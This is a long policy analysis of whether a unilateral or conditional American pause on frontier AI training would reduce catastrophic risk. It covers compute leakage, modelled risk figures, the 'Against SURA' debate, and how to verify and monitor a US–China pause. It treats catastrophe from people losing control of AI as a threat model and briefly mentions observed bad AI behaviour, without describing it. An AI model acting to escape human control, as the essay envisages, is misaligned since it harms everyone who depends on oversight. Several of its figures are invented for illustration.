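A carbon price probably causes less leakage than an AI moratorium would, because a cement maker can pay the price and stay, while a laboratory can't pay to continue under a moratorium. But the best chips need export licences, while cement and steel cross borders fairly freely, so AI work may be harder to move. The harm from leaked compute also depends on who gets it, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from. Compute spread over ten minor laboratories is less worrying than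 the same amount added to China's best one.

Carbon leakage also shrinks as climate policy covers more of the world. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, covering another 10% of global emissions lowers the predicted leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. They cite a model by Paroussos and colleagues in which leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort. I wouldn't apply those numbers to AI, but there too, a policy that covers more of the industry leaves less of it outside to expand.

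### Why size matters

The table uses each country's share of AI capacity as its share of frontier training. The shares for China and the United States are Epoch AI's for 2025.

| Country that stops | Growth needed abroad to replace it all | Most that could leak if foreign capacity grew by an extra 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A small country with 1% | 1% | 100% |
| China, with 15% | 18% | 57% |
| The United States, with 75% | 300% | 3% |

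The rest of the world could absorb the small country's training without noticing. To replace America's, it would have to quadruple its capacity.

The American figure is too optimistic in one respect, because foreign companies could move chips from other work to training. Suppose a fifth of all AI compute goes to frontier training. An American halt would then stop 15 units of compute out of a world total of 100, while foreign countries would have 20 units doing other work, 12 of them in China. If every foreign country except China gave up all its other AI work, together they could replace 8 of the 15 units, or just over half. No government or company would go that far, but full replacement is physically possible if China is included.

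Skills are even more concentrated than chips. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, drawing on Epoch AI's database, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. A laboratory in a third country would have to learn how to train such models as well as find the hardware.

By contrast, if Britain or France imposed a moratorium, companies could move banned work abroad. Google could move a training job from London to America, probably with many of the same people directing it. Europe already keeps only 60% of its elite AI researchers, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so many of those who remain would know somebody who had moved.

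No small country has tried a moratorium on frontier training, but Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Developers built heavily in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, which also had cheaper land and power. Some of that construction would have happened anyway, so this is only a rough example of leakage from a small state.

Recent local moratoria in the United States are limited evidence of whether a national one would push data centres abroad. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* listed eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects in November, along with 20 large sites under construction and 76 in operation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that moratoria matter less than people think and count 60 GW of data centres under construction. Nobody seems to have tracked where the blocked projects went. A developer turned away by one county can apply to another,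 so most of the leakage probably stays inside the country, but a national ban would remove that option.

### Leakage to allies and to China

Training that moved from America to Britain would be about as dangerous as before, but Washington could withhold chips, send inspectors or persuade the British government to join the moratorium. A wider moratorium would reduce leakage in the same way as a larger climate coalition. Washington has far less influence over a laboratory in Shanghai.

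The Gulf and South-East Asia fall in between. Their governments want American chips and will accept conditions to get them, but they also rent data centres to Chinese customers. American capacity that moved there could therefore help China unless Washington enforced its new limits on remote access.

Even a low American leakage rate could matter if the leakage went to China, because China starts with so much less compute. If America has nine times as much, 5% of America's research compute equals about 45% of China's. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, that gain would make Chinese research about a fifth faster and shorten the catch-up time in the earlier example by a month. Export controls should keep the real figure well below 5%. But a moratorium could leave Nvidia with unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for selling them to China, and allowing those sales would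 undo much of the protection that America's size provides.

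## Would a pause that nobody copied still reduce the danger?

A country that paused AI development alone could make the world safer even if it lost its lead, or more dangerous even if it kept its lead. Catch-up times and leakage rates describe only how far the country is ahead of its rival or behind it. They don't measure the total risk, which is the chance that AI built anywhere causes a catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of it. The pause's effect on that risk also depends on how dangerous each country's work is, what researchers do with the extra time, and whether the danger ends when the first country finishes.

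### When position and risk move apart

In Gan's model, a country finishes when its AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In each country, keeping a powerful model in use carries some risk every month, and each advance to a stronger model adds risk because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety research reduces both risks, but the follower learns from it only half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

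If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for twelve months and moves its research compute to safety while the follower races on, the chance falls to 29%. If both pause for twelve months, it is 27%. On these numbers, a pause by the leader alone reduces the danger almost as much as a mutual pause.

In the model, a pause that nobody copies still reduces the danger, partly because the leader accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of danger when it races. The follower also spends the whole twelve months catching up to the level where the leader stopped, and its AI is assumed to be harmless until it gets there. When the leader restarts, it knows much more about safety, and it still finishes first because its research is more than seven times as fast as the follower's.

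Other ways of slowing down give very different results. In every row of the table, the follower races.

| What the leader does | Does it keep the lead? | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | Yes | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | Yes, barely | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | No | 71% | 96% |
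| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | Yes | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models to do AI research | Yes | 87% | 97% |
| Slows down to stay under a monthly risk ceiling | Yes | 97% | 99% |

If the leader pauses without doing any safety research, it loses the lead, but the total risk still falls. The last two rules, the ceiling and the rule about older models, raise the total risk even though the leader keeps its lead and its own programme becomes safer. With no rival, the ceiling would cut the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would cut it to 68%. But both rules slow the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up and has dangerous models of its own.

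This complicates the case for AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which calls a well-run risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal regulation. Its proposal would let Washington relax the ceiling if China accelerated, while Gan's ceiling doesn't adjust to the follower's progress. The proposal might therefore avoid the worst of the problem, but only if regulators could tell that the follower was catching up and were willing to loosen a safety rule at the most dangerous moment.

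### If the loser keeps going

The 29% figure holds only if the country that finishes first ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI to stop a dangerous project abroad. Gan assumes this rather than deriving it from the model. If both programmes run to completion instead, the risk is 99% after a race and 94% after the unilateral pause. In that case, even a mutual 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk, compared with 7% when the first finisher ends the danger.

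If two countries each run an independent 75% risk of catastrophe, the chance that both avoid it is only 25% × 25%, or about 6%. A follower that does less safety research lowers that chance further, and the leader can't undo that by being careful.

The assumption that a country could shut down its rival's AI programme should make supporters of a pause uncomfortable. That ability would be close to the decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman think might provoke an attack. It makes a pause look very effective in the model, but it would also give China a reason to keep racing.

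The follower's knowledge of safety greatly affects the risk if both countries finish. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk after a unilateral pause would be 62% instead of 94%. If it kept its slower research but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. This strengthens the Center for American Progress' case for publishing safety research even if China publishes nothing in return. A pause would also lose much of its value if its results stayed secret.

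### What a year of safety research might buy

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a single developer with no rival. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Another month of pausing lowers *H* by *mA* − *w*, where *m* is the rate at which the month's research reduces later hazard, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard from keeping the present model in use for that month.

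At the start, with research compute moved into safety, *m* is 0.186 and *w* is only 0.002, so the first month removes about 0.26 of the 1.39. If the developer follows its original schedule after the pause, the formula gives a risk of 55% for a three-month pause, 37% for six months, 24% for nine and 15% for twelve, compared with 75% without a pause. The shorter pauses may be the realistic ones, because a six-month lead would last only six to nine months if the Chinese research effort were stronger.

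Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Gan set its productivity in the model so that a year's pause with an ordinary amount of safety work would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Both percentages come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which gave the 40% as an estimate for a system of risk caps, not a pause. Because the model assumes that safety research works about this well, its results are not evidence that it does.

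If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could be harmful, because dangerous models would stay in use for longer. In Gan's example, limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute would then raise the developer's risk by about five points, and allowing only older models to do AI research would raise it by 17.

Critics of the 2023 pause proposals thought a pause would make safety research worse. Researchers could have tested their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models, which the critics already considered well behaved. Safety work was also hard to separate from capability work, so stopping one might stifle the other. The critics pointed to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no powerful general models to study and produced a lot of theory that proved of little use.

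That was a reasonable argument against stopping in 2023, as Amodei accepts, but it is weaker today. After July's attack on Hugging Face, researchers have enough bad behaviour to study. The argument still applies to a very long halt, because lessons from one generation of models may not carry over to much stronger ones.

A pause also leaves the trailing country with less to copy or steal. The AI Futures Project thinks America could have a larger lead at the most dangerous stage if it slowed down while rushing to improve security, since racing might produce a superhuman model for China to steal.

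### Use the lead now or save it?

If a country uses its lead to pause this winter, it won't have that lead for a pause in 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks a month of pause is more valuable later, because the risk of going too fast is higher then, and more capable AI can help with safety research and governance.

Gan's calculations only partly agree. They compare twelve-month pauses starting at different times during an 18-month takeoff, again for one developer without a rival.

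| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Safety knowledge that survives the whole takeoff | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| The same | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

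An early pause protects everything that comes after it, but a developer that pauses late already has a dangerous model. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons also go out of date. Even then, waiting nine months improves the result by only about three points. Waiting makes more sense if the takeoff is slower. In the two-country model, if the takeoff lasted 36 months, the leader would do best to wait almost 15 months before pausing, though the risk would still be 49%.

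"Early" in this table is still later than today. Month zero is when AI can fully automate software engineering, and median forecasts from members of the AI Futures Project place that between 2027 and 2030. The table therefore doesn't support a halt in December 2026. The forecasters are confident that aggressive pacing would be good from about month zero, but they disagree about starting now. Some think starting now would clearly help, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good.

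If a country's first pause seemed pointless, voters might refuse to support another when it mattered more. Campaigners reply that nobody can time public support so precisely and that people become more willing to pause as the idea becomes familiar. The AI Futures Project adds that a government waiting for the right moment might change its mind or notice the milestone too late. It recommends trying moderate pacing now, so that officials learn how to do it before they need to slow development sharply.

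### Would unused compute cause a sudden jump?

The 2023 critics also feared that chips would keep improving during a pause. Laboratories could use all the extra computing power as soon as the pause ended, and AI might then improve too quickly for anyone to test one model before the next arrived. The critics cited a rate at which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause, but only about a third more after a one-year pause.

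Companies also keep buying more chips, which matters far more over a short period. In Gan's model, a laboratory that paused for a year would restart with four times as much compute and do research twice as fast as before.

In the model, a twelve-month pause at the start would lower the developer's risk by almost five points even if researchers learned nothing during it, because the developer would later pass through the dangerous levels faster and spend less time at each one. If the pause started after about month 13, the danger of waiting would outweigh this benefit.

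But the result assumes that an advance is equally dangerous however fast it comes, so doubling the speed of progress only doubles the danger per month from advancing. The critics worry that faster advances are more dangerous, because researchers have less time to find and correct faults. Gan acknowledges that the jump could add to the risk if they are right, so the model doesn't settle the disagreement.

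A government could prevent the jump by limiting how much compute laboratories use when they restart. After a year's pause, a laboratory that had used half its compute for capability research could follow its old schedule with an eighth, which is a quarter of the research compute it would otherwise have by then. On Parrack's figures, however, a leading Chinese laboratory has about 29% as much compute as its American counterpart, slightly more than that quarter. If America had already lost its lead, a cautious restart could let China pull ahead.

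The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder", but worries about it less in a national pause than in an international one, which might last for years or decades.

### How hard is it to make AI safe?

People who agree about China can still disagree about a unilateral pause because they disagree about alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. Suppose the leader would finish first if it didn't pause. Let *c* be the risk if it doesn't pause, *p* the risk if it pauses and still finishes first, and *f* the risk if the follower finishes first. Pausing reduces the total risk if the chance that it lets the follower finish first is below (*c* − *p*) / (*f* − *p*). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

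| How hard is alignment? | *c*: leader, no pause | *p*: leader, after a pause | *f*: follower | Pausing helps if the chance of losing is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for a careful developer | 5% | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| Hard, but extra time helps | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Almost impossible in the time available | 95% | 94% | 97% | 33% |

If alignment is easy for careful developers, a pause gains little and America's lead is worth protecting. Anthropic holds that whether the technology is safe will depend partly on where the most capable systems are built first. CAISI found weaker safeguards in the Chinese models it tested, which gives that view some support. If alignment is hard but extra time would help, a pause could be worth a large risk of America falling behind.

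If alignment is almost impossible in the time available, it hardly matters who finishes first, since the total risk changes by no more than two percentage points. A pause would then be valuable mainly because it would delay the catastrophe and give other governments more time to agree to a longer halt. This is close to Barnett and Scher's position.

Some supporters of a pause argue that opposing a unilateral American pause requires four beliefs: that alignment is basically easy, that foreign developers aren't interested in safety, that those developers would catch up quickly, and that they would be very unlikely to slow down too, even under American pressure. These supporters more or less accept the third belief but doubt the others, so they think it unlikely that all four are true.

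Opponents of a pause don't need to believe this much. Someone could think alignment is fairly hard and Chinese developers are only somewhat less careful, and still oppose a pause that was long enough to give China a good chance of winning. The four beliefs also tend to go together, because a developer uninterested in safety probably won't slow down voluntarily, so multiplying their separate probabilities would make the combination seem less likely than it is. Anthropic's fear of authoritarian rule is a separate objection, because a Chinese superintelligence could be perfectly under control and still serve a repressive government.

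But the opponents' argument does depend on something like the third belief. If China would take a year to catch up, a three-month halt would put little of the American lead at risk.

For someone who thinks alignment is hard, whether a unilateral pause reduces the danger can also depend on its length. Suppose a good outcome requires America both to finish first and to solve alignment, and that racing gives it a 75% chance of finishing first but only a 25% chance of solving alignment. The chance of a good outcome is then about 19%. If slowing down raised the chance of solving alignment to 50%, it would be the better choice as long as America's chance of finishing first stayed above 37.5%. A short pause could easily meet that condition, but an indefinite one that China ignored almost certainly could not.

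## Can a pause be conditional and still be believed?

A pause that ends if nobody copies it would put only part of America's lead at risk, but that also makes it weaker evidence of restraint. In an earlier example, with invented numbers, an exploitative leader valued dominance at 10, a restrained leader valued it at 2, and either would gain 2 from being believed. A pause would then distinguish the restrained leader from the exploitative one only if it cut the leader's chance of dominance by more than 20 percentage points. A short pause with a guaranteed exit might cut it by only five points, in which case both kinds of leader would pause.

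A conditional pause can work because it gives the rival a reason to follow that doesn't depend on goodwill. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, a rival facing an unconditional halt gets 3.2 by racing on and 2.5 by stopping. If the leader is certain to restart, racing on leads to a mutual race worth 1.0 to the rival. If we ignore what the rival gains before a restart, stopping becomes its better choice once the chance of a restart exceeds (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. China would therefore have to believe that America would restart if China kept racing, and that America would stay stopped if China stopped too.

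### The quarrel over "Against SURA"

Most of this autumn's argument about conditional pauses concerned companies. Scott Alexander started it with a post called "Against SURA", which stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, which covers companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious problem. Under SURA, the companies stop, the employees quit and the countries ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever everyone else does. Alexander objects that they do so "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

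He sorts the alternatives into Plan A, which is to work for a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Plan C in four steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies race to widen their lead, then pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They spend the pause making one system as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

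By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander prefers Plan A but expects it to fail, so he thinks many of the futures that go well depend on Plan C. If careful companies stopped now, or their careful staff left, nobody would be left to carry out Plan C. Decker (2026) sides with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that companies need a lead to take precautions that set them back, and that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) In June, Anthropic had given a similar warning about less cautious rivals, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

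Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander less than his title suggests. He accepts that Plan A probably won't happen, and that SURA carried out in full would damage Plan C. But he tentatively expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans on the margin. That defence is much weaker for a national moratorium, because it stops every laboratory in the country at once, while one more resignation is a marginal step.

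Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped frontier training, and perhaps smaller capability experiments. It defines the pause around its own teams, which is easier than agreeing a definition with competitors, and works with others to strengthen that definition over time. Its researchers keep their jobs and move to alignment and products. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training, so Irving's design includes the plan that SURA lacks.

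Buterin objected to Plan C itself. He thinks it amounts to the same thing as cruder calls to win the race, because both rest on the argument that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He judges a strategy by what would happen if everyone adopted it. Alexander answered that he had never opposed bargaining. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him ranking a mutual pause first and a pause among the most careful companies second. He rejects pressing the better side to "unilaterally surrender" when bargaining fails, which he compares to asking Ukraine to stop fighting, or a country to scrap all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

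Ben Pace offered a different comparison, in which a government with plenty of nuclear weapons learns that a rival is secretly building enough of its own to threaten human extinction and take power from that government. A third country is racing to make the same threat first, so that it can seize power and then disempower the rival. Pace asks whether the government should reward or punish the third country after stopping the rival.

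Buterin's test is even harder for states to pass than for companies. A Chinese official could read Plan C, conclude that China was the careful party and race for the same reasons. Decker's argument also applies to states, since it is close to Anthropic's case for keeping the American lead. Alexander's comparisons are already about states, but they don't fit a conditional pause well, because a country that stops training for three months still has its weapons, chips and models. A ceasefire that lapses if the enemy keeps firing would be a closer comparison.

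Other parts of the exchange don't apply to governments. A government has no equivalent of resigning in protest. Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices partly to attract recruits, also has no obvious counterpart between Washington and Beijing.

### From announcement to deadline

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project recommends a conditional national pause. America would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

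A law along these lines would need dates and definitions. Suppose Washington warned Beijing privately and then stopped frontier training for 90 days. The table shows one possible schedule. The last column gives America's remaining lead if that lead was six months at the start and China trained throughout. The lower figure applies if China gains nothing from diffusion, and the higher one if it gets 80% of its progress that way.

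| Day | What China must have done | Lead left, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 6.0 |
| 30 | Publicly ordered its laboratories to stop | 5.0 to 5.1 |
| 60 | Declared its large data centres | 4.0 to 4.2 |
| 90 | Let inspectors into the sites they chose | 3.0 to 3.5 |

A ban on large training runs alone might slow AI development very little. Anthropic recently delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Krym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in such a close race. But the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. Even so, a pause meant to impress Beijing would also have to cover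 experiments on new methods. Irving's company could decide which experiments its own teams should stop, but a law would need one definition that fitted every laboratory and didn't also ban safety research.

**What counts as matching.** Beijing could meet the 30-day condition with only a written statement. The declarations listing sites are more useful because inspectors can compare them with power use and chip purchases, although they can leave sites out. Access on day 90 is the hardest condition to fake, and Chinese officials would resent it most. America would have to offer the same access to its own data centres, or the demand would look like spying.

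If the president alone judged whether the terms had been met, Beijing would suspect that he could declare them unmet whenever he wanted to restart. A joint commission would be more acceptable to China but might deadlock, so the law has to specify what happens in that case. One option is for training to resume on day 90 unless an independent panel certifies that China has matched the pause. That makes the threat to restart more believable, because nobody has to decide to carry it out. Lifland instead leans towards continuing the pause until China's refusal is clear.

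With an automatic restart, China would still worry that the panel might unfairly withhold its certificate. Washington could address that worry with a reducible cost, such as a deposit it would forfeit if it restarted after China had met the terms.

If China did nothing, American laboratories would restart with a lead of about three months. By Gan's formula, with 80% diffusion, the lead would grow from 3.5 months at the restart to 4.3 three months later and 4.9 after six months. Without diffusion, it would stay at 3.0 months. If the lead had been only three months when the pause began and China did all its own research, China would catch up on the day of the deadline.

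### Acting on ambiguous evidence

Irving raises a difficulty with his own proposal. He argues that a conditional pause isn't simply easier to ask of a company than an ordinary one, because the company must promise to act on "ambiguous, game-theoretically-informed evidence" about what others are doing. Companies rarely act on such evidence.

Governments have intelligence agencies to help them judge whether a rival has stopped, but they would still find it hard. Suppose that on day 90 of a pause, American officials put the chance that China had stopped at 50%. They then receive an intelligence assessment. Such assessments are favourable 80% of the time when a country has stopped and 40% of the time when it hasn't. A favourable one should raise their estimate to 67%, and an unfavourable one should lower it to 25%.

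With Gan's payoffs, America should stay stopped as long as the chance that China has also stopped is above 21%, because a restart would set off a mutual race. The unfavourable assessment alone wouldn't justify restarting, but a second, independent one would lower the estimate to 10%, and America should then restart.

Few politicians would reason like this. Many in Congress would treat a 25% chance that China had stopped as a 75% chance that it was cheating, and in 1961 some American officials wanted to resume nuclear testing merely because the Soviets might have been testing in secret. But a government that did follow the arithmetic would be easy to exploit, because China would only have to keep the apparent chance that it had stopped above about 20%. The best protection is to tie the condition to actions China must take openly, such as admitting inspectors, so that a refusal is obvious.

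### Would America really restart?

Some people doubt that a country could resume AI development where it left off. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment is driving AI progress, that investors are easily scared off, and that a pause would probably mean an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and research. The researcher Katja Grace takes nearly the opposite view in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks there is little risk of development staying stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so useful.

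Grace and wolajacy could both be right, since they have different periods in mind. A restart that took an extra year would hardly matter to Grace's argument, but it would lose America the race. For a 90-day pause, wolajacy's fear seems exaggerated. OpenAI stopped and restarted its largest jobs within two weeks, and companies could keep earning money from existing models. If investors did panic, the pause would cost America more and so be a more credible signal of restraint, but China would have less reason to fear a restart.

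Fear of AI can also undermine the threat to restart. With Gan's payoffs, which assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a mutual race, the leader does better by restarting than by waiting while a rival advances. But Gan's separate simulation of AI development puts that chance at 80%. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting, so its threat is not believable and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. In the simulation, the threat becomes believable after about six months, once safety research has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe.

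Barnett and Scher's idea of a halt that signals danger is hard to combine with a conditional pause, because the more convincingly the United States showed that it feared frontier training, the less China would expect the United States to resume it.

### If China says yes

Once both countries had stopped, each would worry that the other was training in secret. Gan models this as a game about monitoring. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for monitoring, and each then decides whether to comply or cheat. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it goes undetected for long enough, but 1.0, the value of a mutual race, if its rival finds out in time and restarts. Complying is worth 2.5, less the cost of monitoring.

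Monitoring has to pass two tests:

1. **It must deter.** Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and *w* the number of months in which exposure would still be in time. The chance of being caught is then 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *m* has to be at least 0.383/*w*.
2. **It must be worth paying for.** A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a mutual race. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* for each country, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

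Both conditions hold only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader, so the agreement meets this threshold. The monitoring can be so light that it would take an average of 31 months to expose a cheat.

But monitoring that deters a calculating government may not stop a reckless one. A country that cheated anyway at this level of monitoring would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. Even at the highest level the two countries would pay for, a secret programme that began on the first day would have about a 51% chance.

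### Why the time to respond shrinks

Companies would keep installing chips during the pause, if only to serve customers. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and takes less time to reach the leader's level. The gap in capability stays the same, but each country has less time to respond. The table shows how this changes over a planned 36-month pause.

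| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of complying, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the value of complying falls below the value of racing, which is 1.0. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would be willing to pay for it. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned pause would remain for a cheat to catch up. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. A leader that needed two months to restart could rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

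An agreement can also last longer if it covers safety. If the follower had to match the leader's safety research, a mutual pause would be less risky and therefore worth more to both countries. In the example, cooperation would then last until month 25.5.

These dates assume a follower that does very little research of its own. When Gan gives it research equivalent to about 7% of the leader's compute, and less diffusion to compensate, cooperation ends at month 8.0. At about 18%, it ends at month 2.5. China's actual share of compute is closer to these cases than to Gan's baseline, so the earlier dates are probably more relevant. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation in the 18% case would last between one and two years. Whether the two countries can have any agreement may therefore depend on the cost of monitoring.

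The game also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is valuable in itself, perhaps because a follower that cheats could use its temporary lead. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, that follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

*Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a plan to deal directly with the growth of compute, proposed by a group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley. The plan is to stop making chips that can train frontier models and gradually replace existing ones with chips that can only run approved models. The group thinks such a pause could last at least a decade if world leaders would rather pause than race, provided they could trust or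 check one another. With fewer training chips, the time to respond would stop shrinking. But America couldn't do this first and still threaten to restart, because it would have given up the chips it needed.

### Other ways to slow down

A 90-day pause isn't the only compromise between a convincing signal and a safe lead.

| Design | Strength of the signal | Exposure, starting from a six-month lead |
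|---|---|---|
| Open-ended halt | Strong | The whole lead, probably within six to nine months |
| 90-day conditional pause | Moderate, if research stops as well as training | About half the lead |
| Small graduated steps | Weak at first, stronger if they continue | Small at each step |
| Pacing above the rival's own speed | Weak | A smaller lead, but not a lost one |
| Pause with chip controls kept | Mixed, because the controls look hostile | Less than an ordinary pause of the same length |
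| Pause to secure laboratories | Very weak | Less, if the security works |

**Graduated steps** could begin with the waiting period that Amodei suggests, during which companies couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90. Lifland estimates that the legal minimum would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. Washington could start with two weeks and lengthen the period whenever Beijing reciprocated, much as in GRIT. But Chinese officials can't easily see how an American company uses its models internally.

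**Pacing** research above the rival's speed keeps the leader ahead, so even a leader determined to win could accept it. That makes it weak evidence of restraint. It also gives up much of the benefit of slowing down. In Gan's model, a country with no rival would do best to put only 0.06% of its compute into capability research, which would cut its risk of catastrophe to 6%. If a follower were racing behind it, the country would lose its lead in about 14 months at that speed. The best constant speed that keeps the lead uses 2.5% of compute and leaves a total risk of 57%, though more safety research would lower that risk.

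**Keeping chip controls** would let a pause last longer. In Gan's baseline, total risk falls from 29% to 24% if the follower's own research speed is cut by a quarter and the pause lasts as long as that allows. But Chinese commentators saw chip controls as proof that Amodei's slowdown was really containment, and they would probably say the same about a pause. Washington could reduce the damage by freezing the controls at their present level and offering to relax them if China matched the pause. Goldstein and Salib's threat to hold China back would then remain in reserve.

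**Securing laboratories** is the reason to stop that requires the least restraint. Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. An exploitative leader would want to prevent theft just as much as a restrained one, so China would learn almost nothing about American intentions. The gain in safety could be larger, though. In Gan's baseline, halving diffusion and again pausing for as long as possible lowers the risk to 18%.

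The advantage of security over chip controls also depends on how much of China's progress is borrowed. If a follower six months behind gets half its progress from diffusion, cutting diffusion by 10% adds about 0.2 months to its catch-up time, while cutting its own research by 10% adds about 0.6. That calculation leaves out the theft of a finished model. A government planning a conditional pause would therefore do well to secure its laboratories first, since a model stolen in the first week would leave it with no lead to return to on day 90.
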